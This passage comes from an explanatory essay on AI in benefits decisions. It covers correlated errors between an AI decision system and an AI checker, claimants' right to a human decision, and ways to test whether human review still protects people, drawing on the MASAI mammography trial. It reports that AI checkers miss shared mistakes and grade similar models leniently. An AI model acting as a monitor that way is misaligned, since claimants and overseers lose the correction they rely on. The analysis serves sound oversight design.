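The platform can still use AI to sort complaints, find the relevant posts and suggest an answer, but it cannot have one system remove the post and another reject the complaint with no person involved. It is not entirely clear how much staff have to do to meet the requirement "under the supervision of". A manager who glances at a weekly chart of complaint outcomes would probably not be enough, because software alone would still decide each complaint. A moderator who reads the post and the user's explanation would clearly be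 enough. Benefits agencies are not bound by this rule, but it is a useful warning against adding a second program and calling it a review.

### Why two systems can make the same mistake

A second AI system can do much of what an appeal officer does. Current language models can read a letter and a payslip, and an agency can connect one to its payment system, which would give it the powers an adequate substitute needs. It costs little enough to use on every decision, and fatigue does not affect it. How well it catches errors depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the first system.

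The overlap has several causes. Both systems may receive the same incomplete data, such as the care worker's bank deposits without her payslips. The agency may give both the same faulty instruction about how to count income. The systems may be built on the same model, or on different models trained on much the same text. And if the second system receives the first one's answer, it may simply repeat that answer.

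*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes than others did. But the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so buying the checker from another supplier may help less than expected.

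Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so the researchers built a measure that subtracts the agreement their accuracy would produce by chance. On this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. When one model graded another's answers, it tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. A model used as a checker would therefore be most lenient toward systems that share its mistakes, although an agency most needs it to object to those mistakes.

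Both studies tested models that are now outdated, mostly on exam-style questions. Later in 2025, *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reported that different models also gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. None of these studies shows how often a current model would miss another system's errors in benefit claims.

The example office shows what is at stake. (Its figures are all invented.) It makes 3,000 wrong decisions a year and buys a checker that misses 10 per cent of errors. If those misses have nothing to do with the first system's mistakes, 300 wrong decisions remain. Suppose instead that the checker shares the first system's mistake in 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and misses 10 per cent of the others:

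- it misses all 3,000 × 0.60 = 1,800 shared mistakes;
- it misses 1,200 × 0.10 = 120 of the rest;
- 1,920 wrong decisions remain.

The catch rate is 36 per cent, not the 90 per cent the supplier gave. The supplier may still have been honest if it tested the checker on typical errors rather than the ones this system makes. The 60 per cent here measures something different from Kim's figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. The office needs to know how often the checker misses the first system's wrong decisions.

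Even this disappointing checker corrects 1,080 errors, compared with 900 for the office's hurried officers. If it also wrongly changes 0.5 per cent of correct decisions, as they did, the office ends the year with 2,405 wrong decisions instead of 2,585. The officers correct more errors only if the overlap exceeds two-thirds. An agency with poor human review should take this comparison seriously.

But the remaining errors can keep affecting the same people. If both systems count wages by the date they reach the bank, they will refuse the care worker every time she applies after a late payment. If she applies three times, a hurried officer who catches 30 per cent of such errors has about a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one, assuming that each attempt is independent. Two systems that share the mistake will never catch it. Officials may also be too confident in a result when two systems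 give the same answer.

A checker is useful mainly when it has different information from the first system. The office could give it the payslips, ask it in which month the claimant earned each payment, and hide the first system's answer until it has replied. A model from the same supplier might then catch the mistake that a rival's model would repeat if given only the bank total.

The office could also send disagreements to officers instead of letting the checker overrule the first system. The checker would flag 1,080 wrong decisions and, at the same false-alarm rate, 485 right ones. Reviewing these 1,565 files for 18 minutes each would take about 470 hours. If officers caught 75 per cent of the wrong decisions among them, as the office expects from reviews of that length, about 2,190 wrong decisions would remain overall, fewer than if the checker decided alone. The office would still have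 about 2,860 of its old 3,333 review hours, and could use some of them to check refusals where the two systems agree.

### Is a person owed a human decision?

Even if a program passed every test of accuracy and caught the late-wages mistake, it would remain unclear whether a claimant could still insist on a person. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* gives the popular answer that a machine may recommend but should never decide. This rule matches what the courts allowed in *Morgan* and *Raddatz*, but it is not enough by itself. An agency could satisfy its wording by having officers sign the program's refusals unread. The rule also doesn't explain why a person should decide if the program does it better.

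In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment without relying on the claim that humans are more accurate, which they expect to weaken as machines improve. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, but software cannot be one. They add that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

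Their main example is the criminal jury, and the argument loses some force in a benefits office because an officer with a secure job may never need to claim. But she could lose that job and apply next year, which a program could not. The argument also depends on her exercising judgment, so it doesn't support signing decisions unread. Under this argument, software could collect evidence, suggest a result and do tasks that hardly involve judging anyone, such as adding up a wage bill, but a person would have to make any decision that amounts to judging someone, such as whether a claimant lied about her income.

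*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part and the need for reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. People's reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's, and their decisions can be just as biased. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. An agency would have to show that its system was accurate enough, did not discriminate and used personal data properly.

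This would allow software to decide both the claim and the appeal. But calibration is measured across thousands of decisions, and a claimant knows only her own. The care worker could not tell from her refusal letter that a generally accurate program was wrong about most people whose employers pay late. Huq's right would be of little use to her unless the agency published error rates for groups like hers, or an advice organisation could obtain them.

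In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh argues that a machine should be judged by its results and not by how it reaches them, just as nobody inspects a human judge's brain. He imagines a panel of experts comparing written decisions by a program and by human judges without knowing which is which. If the program's decisions persuade the panel at least as well as those of an average human judge, he sees no good reason to refuse it the job.

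An agency could run a version of Volokh's test, but the test is weak where the facts are in dispute. A refusal stating that April deposits exceeded the limit is wrong but clear and well reasoned, and a panel that saw only the bank data might prefer it to an officer's correct but clumsy decision. The panel would also need the payslips and, ideally, the claimant's own account. Even then, the test measures only the quality of the decisions and doesn't address Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's concern.

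The law already settles the question for many decisions. An EU agency that must satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, cannot rely on Huq or Volokh to avoid it. Where the law leaves room, the three views differ most over a claimant who asks for a person after an accurate program has refused her twice. She would get one under Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, at least if the refusal depends on a judgment about her. Under Huq's proposal, she could demand the evidence that the program works and challenge it in court. Under Volokh's test, she would get nothing more once the program had passed, even though it might be wrong about her.

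## Testing whether the new arrangement still protects people

Whichever reform an office chooses, it can find out what claimants lose only by comparing the new arrangement with the old one. It should take these steps in order:

1. Write down what the old review does for people, and choose a measure for each function.
2. Measure the old arrangement.
3. Fix the largest acceptable loss and an absolute minimum.
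4. Run the old and new arrangements side by side.
5. Check the groups most likely to lose.
6. Decide by rules that were in place before the test.
7. Keep measuring after the switch.
8. Keep the means to go back.

### A measure for each function

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for the first step, in which an organisation records the goals of its oversight, the results that would show success, and who has authority to do what. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The table lists possible measures for a benefits office.

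| Function | What to measure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Share of all wrong decisions corrected, and of right decisions made wrong | Files that experts decide again from scratch, and seeded cases |
| Fitting the rule to unusual facts | How often someone notices the circumstance and can act on it | Past unusual cases, run through both arrangements |
| Hearing the person | How many refused claimants reach someone who can change the result, and what comes of it | Call records, interviews and complaints |
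| Answering for the result | Whether the responsible person had the power, information and time to prevent an error | A few real errors, traced back |
| Exposing recurring faults | Time from the first corrected case to a repair of the software | Correction records |

The first measure covers all wrong decisions, including those no reviewer saw. The catch rate leaves those out, so an office could raise it by sending reviewers only files with obvious mistakes.

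Error counts can't show whether anyone listened to the claimants. Somebody from outside the office should interview randomly chosen claimants from both arrangements and ask whether they understood the reason for the decision, could explain their side and got an answer to what they said. The interviews have to include people who never complained. Complaint records help explain what went wrong, but the number of complaints is a poor measure because it also falls when people give up.

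### How much loss is acceptable

Suppose that in a trial the old officers correct 15 of 50 known errors and the new arrangement corrects 10 of 50. A standard test finds no statistically significant difference, but the trial is too small for the office to conclude that nothing has changed. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 27 percentage points to a gain of 7.

A non-inferiority test requires the office to show that the new arrangement is not much worse than the old one. Before the trial, the office sets a margin, such as a loss of five percentage points. Afterwards, it calculates the range of differences consistent with the results, usually a 95 per cent confidence interval. The new arrangement passes only if that range excludes losses of five points or more. In the example office, whose figures are all invented, the old officers correct 30 per cent of errors. With 1,320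 known errors in each arm of the trial, a new arrangement that corrects 33 per cent passes, because the range runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 6.5. One that corrects 28 per cent fails, because the true loss could be as large as 5.5 points.

With 3,000 errors a year, a margin of five percentage points means that 150 more people keep a wrong decision. Someone who answers to claimants should decide, before seeing any results, whether that is acceptable. Otherwise, the office will be tempted to pick a margin that its reform can meet.

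The main risk is that a new arrangement passes by matching a review that never worked. If the old officers had corrected only 4 per cent of errors, a five-point margin would let the office abolish review altogether. The office therefore also needs an absolute minimum, based on what the law requires and how serious the harm is, such as correcting half of all wrongful refusals before they take effect. An arrangement that only matched the old review would fail that standard.

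Carelessly identifying errors also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose reviewers correct 30 per cent of errors under the old arrangement and 20 per cent under the new one, but half of the supposed errors in the trial were correct decisions. Reviewers would leave nearly all of those alone, so the measured shares would be about 15 and 10 per cent, a loss of five points instead of ten. An office that wants its reform to pass has little reason to look for such mistakes, so outsiders should check how it identified the errors.

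### How many errors the test needs

If the two arrangements are equally good, the number of known errors needed in each arm is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,320.

The 0.30 is the share of errors that both arrangements correct, and the 0.05 is the margin. The 1.96 gives an arrangement that is really five points worse at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The 0.84 gives an equally good arrangement an 80 per cent chance, which statisticians call the test's power.

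If 3 per cent of decisions are wrong, experts have to redo about 44,000 decisions from scratch in each arm to find 1,320 errors. At 18 minutes each, both arms would take 26,400 hours, or about eight years of the office's review budget.

A reform that is much better than the old arrangement can be tested on fewer files. On paper, the triage arrangement corrected about 45 per cent of errors. If it does so in practice, about 90 errors in each arm are enough, or 3,000 files. However, an arrangement that is only as good as the old one would probably fail a test of that size.

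The office can also put every file through both arrangements, with different officers, and let only the old result take effect, so that nobody loses a legally required review during the trial. If the two arrangements differ on only 20 per cent of the errors, the office needs about 630 errors in total, or 21,000 files. Experts need to check only the files on which the arrangements reach different results, because the rest don't affect the comparison. On the earlier figures, each arrangement changes about 1,400 decisions in 100,000, so experts would check at most about 600 of the 21,000 files.

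Experts still need to examine a random sample of the other files, because both arrangements may miss the same errors and fall below the absolute minimum. This design also can't show how claimants would respond to the new decisions, since nobody receives them. To study appeals, delays or hearings, the office has to assign some claimants to the new arrangement at random. In either design, the office should correct every error the experts find as soon as it has recorded what each arrangement did.

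When a sample contains no errors, the "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit on the true error rate of 3 divided by the number of files examined. (If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* files is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.) An office that examines 300 of its 89,000 unreviewed files and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but that still allows for up to 890 wrong decisions. If its experts catch only 75 per cent of errors, the limit rises to about 1,190 wrong decisions.

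### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a file with a known error that the office places among the real files. With seeded cases, the office still needs 1,320 errors in each arm, but it no longer has to search 44,000 files for them. It can make seeded cases from old files in which an appeal or audit confirmed a mistake, after changing the names and dates. The seeded cases have to enter before any triage, or the office will test only its reviewers and not how files are selected. Someone also has to make sure that no letters or payments go out for these cases.

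Seeding makes errors more common than usual. If the office spreads 1,320 seeded cases over a year's 100,000 files, one file in 23 is wrong instead of one in 33. If it fits them all into one month, one in six is wrong. Officers who meet that many errors will probably look harder, as Wolfe's volunteers did, so the trial will overstate how well the review works. A slower trial is therefore more realistic.

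The choice of seeded errors can also mislead. An office that has never noticed the problem with late wages won't seed it, and errors taken from appeals are the kind that claimants can spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article on software security that reports no experiment, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the first system's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. The AI checker in the earlier example missed 64 per cent of the first system's errors but only 10 per cent of typical ones, so its ratio is 6.4. Seeded cases made from typical errors would have made it look far better than it was. The office can compare its officers' results on seeded cases with their results on real errors in the same way.

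Airports have used seeded cases for more than two decades. In threat-image projection, a computer inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the object, the machine displays a message that it was fictional, and if she misses it, the machine alerts her. This lets airports measure how often each screener finds such objects.

Real bombs are so rare that nearly every bomb a screener sees is fictional. The measured rate therefore comes from people who expect to find something every so often. Seeding helps keep them alert, and they might do worse if it stopped. A benefits office that uses seeded cases in a trial should keep using them afterwards, or the review it runs will be weaker than the one it tested. It also has to replace them regularly, because staff learn to recognise old ones.

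### Two radiologists or one

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers in southwest Sweden compared this practice with one in which software chose which mammograms got a second reading. Few agencies could match the scale of that comparison.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the scores from the start, but the researchers told them to read the image before turning on the software's marks on suspicious areas. The women did not know which group they were in. The radiologists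 did, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compares radiologists' workload and the cancers they found with and without AI. The radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and false alarms were almost equal (772 and 765). They also used their own judgment, calling back only 38.9 per cent of the women with the very highest scores despite instructions to call them all back unless the software was obviously wrong.

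Detecting more cancers does not by itself show that women are safer, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and a new method could find more of these while missing dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Because interval cancers are rare, the researchers had planned for 100,000 women so that they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more.

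The final results came out in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, so the new arrangement narrowly passed. Even with more than 50,000 women in each group, the comparison rests on about 175 interval cancers. The best estimate is a 12 per cent fall in interval cancers, but an increase of up to 18 per cent would also fit the data.

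The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist can replace two for most mammograms, but a radiologist still read every image, so it isn't evidence for removing the last one. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers.

MASAI tested only one of the five functions of review, error correction. The reported results do not cover how women experienced the process, who would answer for a missed cancer or how quickly staff could find a fault in the software. Both groups kept one way for women to be heard, because a radiologist could call a woman back over symptoms she had reported. This happened 169 times in the AI group and 180 times in the control group.

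A benefits office could adopt the trial's practice of checking for harm that emerges later. An error that nobody corrected at the time may show up months afterwards in an appeal, a rent debt or a visit to an advice centre.

### Checking groups and deciding

As with triage, an improvement in the total can hide a loss for some people. In MASAI, the radiologists found more cancers overall with AI but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which are often hard to see on a mammogram. Chance could explain the difference. Hernström and colleagues could not compare ethnic groups because Swedish clinics do not routinely record ethnicity.

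The example office should look first at the people the old officers helped and those whom a wrong decision would harm most. A full test for each group is seldom possible. If late wages cause 200 errors a year, the office would need 13 years to collect 1,320 real errors for each arm. With seeded cases and a wider margin of 15 points, it would need about 150 cases in each arm. This smaller test would reveal a collapse in protection for late-paid workers but not a small decline.

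Requiring every group to pass a formal test would also block good reforms. If there are ten groups and each test has 80 per cent power, an arrangement exactly as good as the old one for everybody would pass all ten tests only about 11 per cent of the time, assuming the tests are independent. The office should choose two or three groups for formal tests in advance and have experts read a sample of files from the other groups.

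The office should also decide in advance what to do with each possible result, and set a separate pass mark for each function. If the result is unclear, which is quite likely in a small trial, the office should extend the trial or keep the old arrangement, at least for decisions whose harm it can't undo. It can also check the results partway through and stop if protection has clearly fallen. The MASAI researchers published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed that cancer detection had not declined. Until every woman had joined the trial, they told only one participating radiologist, the lead researcher, about the analysis, so that it would not affect how the others read the scans.

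### Cases that people still decide

After a successful trial, the office can keep a small part of the old arrangement running. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes that an agency adopting an AI tool should reserve a random set of cases for people to decide without the tool, a practice the paper calls prospective benchmarking. Comparing these cases with those decided using the tool shows what the tool changes, including errors that officers have stopped noticing because they rely on it. The agency can also use the reserved cases to hold a contractor to a standard without seeing the contractor's code.

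Cases have to be assigned at random to the old or new arrangement. Engstrom and Ho describe how the US Social Security Administration compared branches that had volunteered for a new way of grouping cases with branches that had refused it. The volunteer branches might have done better only because their managers were more enthusiastic.

Engstrom and Ho discuss weaknesses in the proposal. Officers who have used a tool for years may look only for the problems it usually flags, even when it is switched off. Engstrom and Ho would include people with long experience from before the tool was introduced, but those people eventually retire. Officers who fear for their jobs may also work unusually hard on the reserved cases, while those who like the tool may not try. Engstrom and Ho think the extra effort could be useful because it may reveal errors that the tool should learn to catch, but it would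 also make ordinary human review look better than it is.

They leave open how many cases to reserve. If the example office reserves 1,000 a year, deciding them carefully at 18 minutes each takes 300 hours. The software can decide the same files in the background, with a third person settling any disagreement. At a 3 per cent error rate, about 30 of the software's results will be wrong, and that number will vary by chance between roughly 20 and 40. So the office would notice if the error rate doubled, but not if it rose by a tenth.

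### Protection can fade after the switch

Reserved cases also give officers practice in deciding without the software. Sánchez describes a 2025 study of doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before the doctors began to use AI routinely, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study had no randomised control group, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop. Sánchez treats the finding as a warning sign that needs further testing. It also may not apply to officers, because reading payslips is a different skill from searching live video.

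If officers do lose skill, the office's plan to return to the old review becomes weaker every year. Ghanem recommends scheduling regular practice without the machine and measuring how many seeded faults people find. If four officers share the 1,000 reserved files, each decides about five a week without help.

A falling override rate is another warning sign, though the software may have improved rather than officers having stopped looking. Officers in the example office used to make 1,385 overrides a year. If the software's error rate halved to 1.5 per cent and they worked as before, they would still make about 940. If the office counts only 700, better software can't be the whole explanation. The office can get the error rate for this calculation from the reserved cases.

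The software also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of the program, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. An apparent improvement can therefore change which women get a second reading without finding more of the cancers that radiologists miss. An office should run a fresh set of seeded cases before every major update, and repeat the full comparison if the results move. Ghanem would measure again whenever the model or its supplier changes.

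Finally, someone has to be able to stop the new arrangement, and the office should name that person. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on AI in American public benefits, oversight means actual power to change, suspend or end a system's use. The office should also decide in advance which results require a return to the old review, such as falling below the absolute minimum in two successive quarters. It should keep the old screens and instructions working, and avoid contracts that make going back too expensive. Once a year it can move a tenth of its files back to the old review for a week, to check whether staff can still do it and how long the switch takes.
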